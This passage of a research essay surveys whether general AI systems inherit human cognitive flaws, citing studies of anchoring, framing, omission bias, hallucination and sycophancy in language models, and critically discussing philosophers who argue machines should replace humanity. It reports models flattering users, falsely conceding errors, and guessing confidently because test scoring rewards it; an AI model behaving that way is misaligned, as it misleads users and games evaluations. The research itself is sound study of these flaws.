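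Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested the model in 2018 by varying the penalties for time and errors in an estimation task. As the model predicts, people adjusted their guesses less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for errors was high.

Some anchoring fits this explanation less well. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Starting from an obviously random number seems a poor use of time, although a habit of starting from whatever number somebody has just mentioned may work well in ordinary conversation. But almost any mistake looks sensible if researchers can choose the costs afterwards. The 2018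 experiments are more convincing because the researchers set the costs themselves.

If Lieder and Griffiths are right, human anchoring is partly a good response to thinking being slow and tiring. A computer that can take ten more steps for almost nothing doesn't have that reason to stop early, but it may stop anyway. OpenAI's o3 stuck to its first diagnosis of the patient who had drunk hand sanitiser, although more reasoning would have cost far less than the scans it ordered.

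### When a bias makes estimates better

Even an agent with unlimited time can benefit from a bias if it has little data. Suppose someone wants to estimate a quantity whose true value is 1 from four measurements that scatter around it with a variance of 4. The obvious estimate is the average of the measurements. It is unbiased and has a variance of 4/4 = 1, so its expected squared error is 1.

Now suppose the person always cuts the average in half. The estimate is then 0.5 too low on average, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the squared error. But halving a number also halves its scatter, which divides the variance by four, from 1 to 0.25. The expected squared error is

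0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5,

half of what it was. The biased estimate is better because it gives up a little accuracy on average and gets much less noise in return.

With 400 measurements, the average has a variance of 4/400 = 0.01. Halving the average reduces the variance to 0.0025 but still adds 0.25 for the bias, so the error rises from 0.01 to about 0.25. The table includes the number of measurements at which halving makes no difference to the error, and the best multiplier for each case.

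| Measurements | Error of the average | Error of half the average | Best multiplier | Error with the best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The best multiplier gets closer to 1 as data accumulate but never reaches it. So some bias is always useful to a learner with finite data, but the useful amount is tiny when data are plentiful. A diner who has had one superb meal at a new restaurant should expect the next to be somewhat more ordinary. An average of 10,000 ratings of the same restaurant needs almost no such correction.

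Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton argued in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) that many human rules of thumb work for this reason. In one of their examples, shop managers judge which past customers are still active by assuming that anyone who has bought nothing for some months, typically nine, has gone. Researchers compared this rule with a statistical model that used each customer's whole purchase history. The rule correctly classified 83% of a clothing retailer's customers, and the model 75%. For an airline the figures were 77% and 74%, and for an online music shop the two methods tied. The model had more to estimate, so it was more prone to overfitting.

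Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love qualified this conclusion in 2018. They showed that some well-known rules of thumb are at one extreme of a family of statistical methods, with ordinary regression at the other. Methods between the two extremes predicted best in all their simulations. Giving weak evidence a small weight worked better than ignoring it. People may have to ignore it because weighing everything is too much work, but a computer can adjust the weights to the amount of data it has.

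The best reply to the claim that human abilities require human errors is that many human biases suit the small amounts of time, memory and data that people have. A machine with different amounts should have different biases, often much weaker ones. It will still go wrong if nobody adjusts it to its own circumstances. For example, halving the average of 400 measurements would be a mistake whether a person did it or a machine was programmed to do it.

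### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

A bias helps only when it fits the facts. Halving the average worked with four measurements only because the true value was near zero. If the true value had been 10, halving would have raised the expected squared error from 1 to 25.25.

The no-free-lunch theorems are a general form of this point. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, lists one for learning from examples and another for optimisation (searching for the best of many options). They state, roughly, that all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Suppose a machine has seen three white swans and must guess whether the fourth is white or black. The fourth swan is white in half of the possible sequences that begin this way and black in the other half. If every sequence counts equally, a machine that expects the pattern to continue does no better than one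 that expects it to break.

To do better than chance, a learner has to assume something about the world before it sees the data. Researchers call such assumptions inductive biases, although they need not lead to errors. The design of an image classifier, for example, often suits the structure of natural pictures. A general machine also needs such assumptions, so it will do badly wherever they are false.

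The theorems do not imply that a general machine must fail at something anybody cares about. They average over all possible problems, including a vast number in which the past gives no information about the future, unlike in the world people live in. *Impossibility Results in AI* also lists cases in which free lunches exist, such as some problems with continuous quantities. The theorems are also not specific to the human pattern of errors. They apply to brains as much as to computers, yet brains are fairly general.

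### The claim that learning a human-like mind is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more ambitious argument against general machines in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour could exist in principle. But they argue that finding such a program by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations it must handle that no real project could supply them.

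They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Her method needs only a non-negligible chance of producing a program that chooses human-like behaviour somewhat more often than a random guess would.

The proof connects her task to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem is to decide, from sample inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could run it on the samples several times and test the resulting programs on new samples.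 If the best program beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if not, none does. Her method would solve an intractable problem quickly, so it cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues extend this argument to building a mind piece by piece, which bears on the extension premise. If engineers could quickly build the separate abilities and quickly join them, they could quickly build the whole mind, which the theorem rules out.

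Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on those samples, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

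Guerzhoy shows the size of the gap by replacing human behaviour with other tasks. The same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, yet neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. It would even imply that it is intractable to learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The proof establishes only that no method can efficiently learn every pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

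One possible repair is to argue that people can carry out any procedure, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict, such as enciphering messages with a secret random key. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited working memory and may only carry out procedures much like known ones. Nobody would be interested in a machine's failure to guess a secret key, either. He claims only that it remains an open question whether learning a human-like mind is tractable.

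His criticism seems right, and it removes the support for the claim about building a mind piece by piece. Van Rooij and colleagues write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough, so it is hard to say what success would count as evidence against their view. Their theorem would also matter less here than it first appears, because it concerns machines that behave as people do. A general machine without human flaws would differ from people by design, perhaps by replacing human strengths instead of reproducing them.

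### Where the flaws come from

These arguments make it possible to sort human flaws by their source. Any finite agent will have some of them. A machine will always have limited memory and computation, rely on assumptions that are sometimes false, and have to stop looking for a better answer at some point. It will also have to leave some questions unanswered or risk getting them wrong. But its limits can be far beyond a person's.

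Other flaws, including tiredness, hunger, panic and much of the noise in human judgement, come from human biology. The theory of finite agents does not require them. Dietrich and colleagues expect machines to help most where they are least like people, and use driving as an example. Engineers can hope to make cars better at spotting hazards, but nobody can reasonably expect human drivers to become less distracted. If Dietrich is right that harmful motives are a product of evolution, most of those come from biology too.

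People also learn flaws from one another, including prejudices, superstitions, outdated medical beliefs and the beginners' maxims that may still hold chess grandmasters back. AlphaZero could learn chess without those maxims because the rules of the game determine who has won, but no comparable rules settle most of what a general machine needs to know.

Some flaws have more than one cause. Anchoring may occur partly because thinking takes any agent time and effort, and partly because people tend to take other people's numbers seriously. Overconfidence may have a biological cause in people but come from training only against copies of itself in KataGo's case.

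A machine can also acquire a human flaw without sharing its original cause. Fear of death has biological causes, and it may partly explain why patients choose differently when they hear survival rates instead of death rates. A language model has no body to protect, but it learns from the writing of people who have that fear, and GPT-4 and Gemini changed their advice on surgery in the same way. In his 1947 lecture, Turing argued that a machine must have contact with human beings to adapt to their standards. For a model that learns from human writing, this contact is also the most likely way to pick up human flaws.

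## Which human errors appear in general-purpose models

Since about 2022, researchers have given general-purpose models psychological tests designed for people, which provides direct evidence on whether human flaws return when a system becomes general. Some human errors have almost disappeared from newer models, others persist, and the models also make some errors that people rarely make.

### How training could pass on errors or remove them

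In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. It predicts better if it picks up the writers' habits, including the bad ones. If writers sound more hopeful after "90% survive" than after "10% die", the model will learn to do the same. But the text also includes logic textbooks and articles about cognitive biases, so a model can learn the right answer to a famous puzzle along with the usual mistake.

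In the second stage, finetuning, developers train the model on examples of good answers. Then they usually have human raters compare pairs of answers, and use reinforcement learning to make the preferred kind more likely. This can remove errors that the raters notice, but they may reward errors they share. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists pretraining text and biased raters among the root causes of cognitive biases in models.

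Reasoning models also train on problems whose answers a program can check. Human opinion doesn't affect the reward, so this training could remove errors, at least on questions with an answer key.

### How general the models are

GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 makes it far more general than Deep Blue or Watson. Language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and models have since worked on open research problems.

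General-purpose models do not combine all the strengths of narrow systems. In August 2025, eight of them played a knockout chess tournament on Google's Kaggle website. OpenAI's o3 won, but Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at about 1200, which is fairly weak for a club player. Another model lost its match because it kept proposing illegal moves. Newer models may play much better. A model can also use a chess engine to choose its moves, but its strength then comes from the engine.

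### Trick questions

A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but most people first think it costs 40 cents. In that case, the potato would cost $1.40 and the total would be $1.80.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave 150 problems of this kind to a series of OpenAI models and a sample of the problems to each of about 500 people. They wrote new problems because the models had probably seen the famous ones during training. They counted the tempting mistake separately from other wrong answers.

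| | Correct | Tempting mistake | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (the last version tested) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The earliest models rarely made the tempting mistake because they did not understand the problems well enough. As models became more capable, they began to make this human error more often than people do, and then stopped making it.

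This is partly because the later models wrote out their working. A language model rereads the whole conversation each time it produces a token, so its own notes serve as a kind of short-term memory. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, the rate of the tempting mistake fell from 80% to 29%. But GPT-4 still got 88% right when told not to explain its answers, so it had also become better at answering quickly. Practice also helped GPT-3, whose accuracy on problems like the one about the potato rose from 0% to about 78% after about 30 solved examples.

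These results show that a model can learn to avoid a particular kind of trap. They provide less evidence about how it handles unfamiliar traps, because all the problems followed one of three patterns.

### Probability and logic

Many people neglect how common something is when they judge evidence for it, as in the problem about the Green and Blue cabs. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested several models for this error, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one version, a test catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 1% of cases are true, a positive result has only about an 8.3% chance of being correct. The models answered such questions almost exactly right, but the problems gave the numbers in a tidy form. When Jhang put similar information into a story, two smaller models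 were off by an average of about 11 and 30 percentage points, although this was a pilot with only four problems.

Another classic error is the conjunction fallacy, or judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. One of Jhang's questions describes Tomasz, who hikes every weekend with a field guide and lists the birds he sees. He is at least as likely to drive a lorry as to drive a lorry and belong to a birdwatching club, because every lorry driver in a birdwatching club is a lorry driver, but the description may make the combination seem more likely. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 never made it in English, while Mistral Large made it 10% of the time.

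Logic provides a harder test, because a model's knowledge of the world can interfere with it. Consider two arguments:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

People are much more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found the same bias in models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. The models also tended to make mistakes on the same arguments as people.

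Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the task is to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The cards to turn over are D and 7, but most people pick D and 3. People do better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Several models also did better with realistic rules. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that extends the finding to other forms of inference.

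The expectations about the world that help a model predict text apparently also interfere with its logic, though the strongest models now seem to be affected very little. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments and compared their accuracy when logic and belief agreed with their accuracy when the two conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points, but it was under 2 in the best models and as high as 46.9 in weak ones. The small gap in the best models weakens the case that this flaw is inseparable from the ability to predict text.

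Belief bias may not fully explain the larger gaps. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. By their totals, 58 of the 78 arguments in the conflict group were valid, compared with 18 of the 82 in the other group. A model that tended to call arguments invalid would show a gap even if belief had no influence on it. This is less of a concern for the small gaps in the best models, since those models made few errors of any kind.

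### Anchoring and framing in reasoning models

Many human biases affect judgements that, unlike the questions discussed so far, have no provably right answer. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) built 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. Many of the tests are about managers' decisions. A test of anchoring might ask what share of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

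Kraishan (2026) used 30 of these scenarios in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* to test whether longer reasoning reduces bias. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each version of a scenario ten times by choosing a numbered option. The bias score is the shift in the average choice between versions divided by the largest possible shift, and it is positive if the shift is in the direction expected of people. With 11 options, for example, a rise in the average choice from 5 to 6.6 gives a score of 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

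| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay close to a number they have just seen | +0.16 |
| Availability | Judge things more likely if examples come easily to mind | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | Stick with a failing project because they chose it | −0.07 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes sound like gains or losses | −0.34 |
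| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.59 |

With just five scenarios for each bias, only the scores for anchoring and framing are statistically reliable. All seven models anchored. Framing also affected the models' choices, but in the opposite direction from people's. A model that does this still has the flaw, because its answer depends on irrelevant wording. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro had shown the human pattern in their advice on lung surgery, so the direction may depend on the model or the scenario. Kraishan suggests that training models to sound rational may have made them overcorrect, but has no direct evidence for this.

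More reasoning did not reliably reduce any of the biases. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the clearest comparison, because its reasoning rose from zero to an average of about 600 tokens as Kraishan raised the limit. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average at every limit, so its result is weak evidence about long reasoning. Asking the models to repeat the numbers in the question reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but by less than a tenth, and the reduction may be due to chance.

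This counts against one explanation of anchoring in models. If Lieder and Griffiths are right, people anchor partly because they stop adjusting once further thought isn't worth the effort. A model that anchors for this reason should anchor less when it thinks for longer, but these models did not, at least over the range Kraishan tested.

Anchoring is weaker where a model knows the answer. Jhang asked models for factual quantities after showing them a number, described as randomly generated, that was 1.5 times too high or too low. On an index where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the answers moved fully with it, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close to 0. But the stronger models already knew many of the answers, which left few for the number to influence. Kraishan used scenarios with no factual answer and tested models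 that were about a year older.

Jhang's other tests also suggest that the newer models can tell relevant information from irrelevant. Saying that chance had made one option the default had no confirmed effect on the models' answers, but they gave considerable weight to advice from someone who had studied the case. When people learn how something turned out, they tend to see it as having been more predictable. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash erred in the other direction, rating an outcome as slightly less likely than they had before when Jhang told them what it was and asked them to set it aside.

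### Moral advice

Moral dilemmas are the clearest case of models being more biased than people. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments, which Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, judged 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good.

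The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. This is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from doing nothing. The models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model could answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call. Both biases persisted when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for 474 new participants and when they used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. On the problems about the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did.

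Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias on a larger set of 218 dilemmas. In one, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The model must decide whether to tell the friend to go ahead in one version, and whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it, in the other. Answering "no" to both shows a preference for doing nothing, because the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. The eight models answered "no" to both versions in between 6% and 55% of dilemmas.

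Within each family, the larger model had less of the bias. For instance, the rate for Llama 3.1 was 49% in the 8-billion-parameter version and 11% in the 70-billion-parameter version. These rates are higher than they would be for moral questions in general, because Lee and colleagues kept dilemmas on which ethical theories disagreed. The average was 30% for these dilemmas and 17% for a random selection from all those they had prepared. They did not test people or any of the leading models of 2026.

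Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the least omission bias, made the opposite mistake by answering "yes" to both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. Some of the prompts that reduced omission bias also made models more prone to this mistake. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that correcting a bias always involves choosing a standard, and that some biases work well in the circumstances people face. That is fair for many single choices, but opposite advice about the same deer is harder to defend, because no view of what should happen to the deer supports both answers.

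### Which stage of training is responsible

Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared three versions of Llama 3.1 in their last experiment. The version finetuned as a chatbot had both biases. The pretrained version had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version finetuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. So the biases came from finetuning on what developers and users want from a chatbot. The preference for inaction may be an exaggerated form of caution, which is often a good quality in a chatbot.

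Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two small pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, that had developed different biases after finetuning on different sets of examples. They finetuned each model on both sets, three times per set with different random seeds, and scored the results on 32 biases.

If the examples caused the biases, models finetuned on the same examples should have similar scores. Itzhak and colleagues tested this with a statistic that runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.10 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.03 by finetuning examples, and 0.01 at random. Pretraining therefore mattered more, although a value of 0.10 means the groups overlapped a great deal. The finetuning method changed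 the models only lightly, which could have favoured this result, but the same pattern appeared in fully finetuned versions of two other models.

Both studies can be right. Before finetuning, T5 had almost no tendency to reject valid arguments because their conclusions were hard to believe (a score of −0.03), but afterwards its score was 0.50. Pretraining may influence which biases a model is prone to, and finetuning may determine how strongly they appear. The lean towards "no" fits this account less well, because people don't have that bias and so it probably didn't come from imitating their judgements.

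### How much the answers vary

Unlike a formula, a language model usually doesn't give the same answer every time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* shows how much this can matter. It put two moral dilemmas to each of two OpenAI models 1,000 times. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge dilemma, getting the same result requires pushing a man in front of the tram.

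| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% | 67% |
| o1-mini, trolley | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 20% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% | 69% |

The last column follows from the others. Two answers agree with a probability equal to the sum of the squared shares, so for GPT-4o on the trolley problem they differ with a probability of

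1 − (0.415² + 0.307² + 0.261² + 0.017²) ≈ 67%.

GPT-4o would probably have given two different kinds of answer if asked about the trolley problem twice. The reasoning model o1-mini was almost perfectly consistent on that problem, but its answers to the other problem varied even more than GPT-4o's.

Developers can remove most of this noise by always taking the most probable token, or reduce it by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings had a similar effect in Goldberg's data, but asking a model 29 times is much cheaper than asking 29 psychologists.

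Noise that comes from wording is harder to remove. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views did not hold up. Training also adds some variation. Itzhak and colleagues' models had noticeably different bias scores even when only the random seed differed. Two companies could use the same training procedure and get models that advise people differently, just as two doctors from the same medical school may disagree.

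### Invented facts

Most people say they don't know when asked for a stranger's birthday, but language models sometimes make up a date. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to both pretraining and post-training.

Language models learn patterns in pretraining, but birthdays don't follow a pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls such facts arbitrary because no rule determines them. A model can learn only the birthdays that its training text contains, and it learns rarely mentioned ones poorly. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning is that when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

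Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a probability c of being right is then worth c points on average, which is better than nothing however small c is. If a wrong answer costs p points, guessing pays only when

c − (1 − c) × p > 0, or c > p / (1 + p).

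In *Jeopardy!* a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, so p is 1 and the threshold is 50%. This is why Watson usually stayed silent when its confidence was lower than that. With a penalty of three points, the threshold would be 75%. Human raters can add to the problem because they often prefer confident answers to hesitant ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

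OpenAI used two of its 2025 models to show how scoring affects results on SimpleQA, a test of short, deliberately difficult factual questions. Without web access, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. If only right answers count, o4-mini does slightly better. If each wrong answer also loses a point, as in *Jeopardy!*, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

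Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend changing how existing tests are scored, rather than adding new tests for made-up answers. If they are right, much of this flaw comes from incentives that developers can change. Newer models that can search the web can also look up some answers they would otherwise guess.

### Agreeing with the user

People sometimes agree with a boss or a friend against their better judgement, and chatbots can do this to a greater degree. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked five chatbots factual questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. The researchers also found, in the comparisons that people make during training, that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

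A model's tendency to flatter people can get worse when developers rely more on users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company said the update had given more influence to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like to hear that they are right, and a model can learn to flatter them without sharing that flaw.

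### Uneven ability

A person who understands why two things together can't be more probable than one of them will usually apply the rule to a new example. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on two versions of the conjunction problem, each about a person's occupation and membership of an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 attempts and an edited version incorrectly in all 500, so its error depended entirely on the wording. Perhaps the original problem, or a very similar one, was in its training data.

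Models that passed one test of consistency failed others. Claude Opus 4.6 made no conjunction errors in *OptimismBench*, but it did worse on questions that tested whether its probability estimates keep moving in the same direction as a cause gets stronger. Its estimates went the wrong way 29% of the time, and the rates for the other four models ranged from 28% to 33%.

Many of these mistakes do not look human. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) notes that studies disagree about how closely models' errors resemble people's. One study it cites found that many wrong answers came from calculation errors, or from correct reasoning that led to an incorrect answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this kind of profile strange intelligence. It makes a model hard to check, because success on one question doesn't reliably predict success on a similar one.

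### Flaws that disappeared, shrank, persisted or arrived

As a rule, the premise that human errors will not return in more general systems is false of these models. They are far more general than any chess program, yet they show anchoring and omission bias. The errors that shrank most are on questions with a provably right answer, which training can reward. Those that persisted mostly concern judgements that nobody can mark as right or wrong. If that explains the difference, better training on checkable problems will not remove the remaining errors.

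In the table, "inherited" means the error resembles a human one and probably comes from human writing or ratings. Several entries are based on models at least a year older than the newest.

| Flaw | In general-purpose models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Absent | A model's weights do not change over a day's use |
| Tempting mistakes on trick questions | Absent in GPT-4 | 0%, against 55% in people (Hagendorff and colleagues) |
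| Very small short-term memory | Reduced | Models reread the whole conversation for each token (Hagendorff and colleagues) |
| Neglect of how common something is | Reduced | Almost no error on tidy problems, large errors by small models on stories (Jhang) |
| Conjunction fallacy | Reduced, but uneven | 0% to 10% in five models (*OptimismBench*), but 500 errors out of 500 in Jev (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*) |
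| Belief interfering with logic | Inherited, then reduced | Present in older models (Lampinen and colleagues), under 2 points in the best later ones (Poddar and colleagues) |
| Noise between identical requests | Reducible | From 2% to 69% disagreement (*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*), which developers can lower |
| Anchoring | Inherited | Present in all seven models (Kraishan), weak where newer models know the answer (Jhang) |
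| Framing | Inherited in some tests, reversed in others | Human pattern in GPT-4's medical advice, opposite pattern in later models (Kraishan) |
| Omission bias | Inherited and amplified | Stronger than in people (Dolan), weaker in larger models (Lee and colleagues) |
| Agreeing with the user | Inherited through ratings and amplified | 98% false admissions by Claude 1.3, and raters' preference for agreement |
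| Leaning towards "no" | New | Present in four models but not in people (Dolan) |
| Sensitivity to option labels | Probably new at this strength | Moral judgements changed with "(A)" and "(B)" (Oh and Demberg) |
| Confidently invented facts | Mostly new | Tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance (Kalai and colleagues) |
| Failure on a near-copy of a solved problem | Mostly new | Jev's opposite results on two versions of one problem (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*) |

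## Whether machines could have human virtues without human vices

Harmful motives are the remaining kind of flaw, and they concern what people want, whereas anchoring and invented facts are failures of judgement. In the moral version of the argument, engineers could leave out these motives too and build a machine that is kind and never cruel. The philosophers Eric Dietrich and Derek Shiller go further and argue that people should build such machines and then let humanity end.

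### Two arguments for better successors

In *After the Humans are Gone* (2007), Dietrich traces much ordinary wrongdoing to evolution. Among langurs, a kind of monkey, a male that takes over a troop kills the previous male's infants. Dietrich thinks stepfathers' abuse of children has a similar origin, and he doubts that education can do much about it. He argues that if thinking is a kind of computation, researchers will eventually discover the algorithms of the human mind. He expects that they could then remove at least some of the parts that cause terrible behaviour and keep the parts behind art and science. He admits that some machines would probably still be bad.

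Success at tasks plays no part in that essay. It does in *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2011), where Dietrich argues in roughly five steps:

1. People can become more moral, and they have a duty to.
2. Evolution limits how far they can get.
3. Machines already exceed people in various capacities, and AI is making progress.
4. Engineers could therefore build machines that have what is good in people without the evolved vices.
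5. Such machines would be morally better than people, so people should build them and then die out.

The third step uses machines' success at single tasks as evidence. But Dietrich doesn't say which capacities he means, or why a machine that beats people at arithmetic is any more likely to be kinder than they are. The fourth step assumes that the success carries over. When he later defends the possibility of moral machines, he argues instead that people are themselves intelligent and partly moral machines. Like Kahneman's remark that there is no magic in the brain, this supports the possibility of machines as good as people, but not better ones.

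In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Shiller openly assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that it will be "comparatively easy" to leave out vices such as cruelty, callousness and prejudice. He adds the principle that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if it changes who will exist. Since resources are finite and artificial creatures could live much better lives, he concludes that humanity should let them replace it. He rules out force and suggests that each human generation could be smaller than the last.

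Shiller uses machine success as evidence only for the first assumption, noting in a footnote that artificial neurons already do the work of real ones with increasingly impressive results. For the second, he says only that human vices come from evolution and are not inevitable in an intelligent being. He later lists three places where a sceptic might disagree: artificial minds may be impossible or undetectable, human value may be irreplaceable, and people may owe little to the future. He does not list the assumption that the vices can easily be left out, though it is probably the weakest point. He does allow that readers who reject his conclusion can treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and this one is a good candidate.

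### Evolution produced the virtues too

Both philosophers expect machines to lack human vices because machines lack the history that produced those vices in people. That doesn't follow, because machines could develop the same vices from other causes.

Dietrich holds that competition between groups in prehistory favoured people who cooperated with their own group and disliked outsiders. If so, altruism and racism partly share an evolutionary source, and a machine without that source starts with neither. Engineers would have to supply the altruism in some other way, and might introduce vices in doing so.

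Some vices are also hard to remove without losing a virtue, because the same preference can produce both. Shiller wants artificial creatures to be loyal but free of arbitrary bias about who belongs to which group. Most people would forgive a father for carrying his own child out of a burning nursery first, but not for hiring that child over a better candidate twenty years later, even though he acts on the same preference both times. A machine would need a sense of when partiality is acceptable.

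Dietrich himself raises the worry that machines incapable of cowardice would also be incapable of heroism, and that machines with a wholly scientific outlook might feel no awe and so create no art or deep science. He replies that they would still wonder at unsolved puzzles such as consciousness. This may answer the worry about science, but it doesn't address courage. If courage means acting well in spite of fear, a fearless machine doesn't have that virtue, although something else might make it enter a burning nursery more reliably than any firefighter.

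### Moral conduct has no agreed score

Developers can test a machine on chess, quizzes and diagnosis because its answers can be checked. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build such a test for ethics. They point out that a chess program does not make a moral decision when it opens with the Queen's Gambit, but a healthcare robot may make one when it puts one patient ahead of another.

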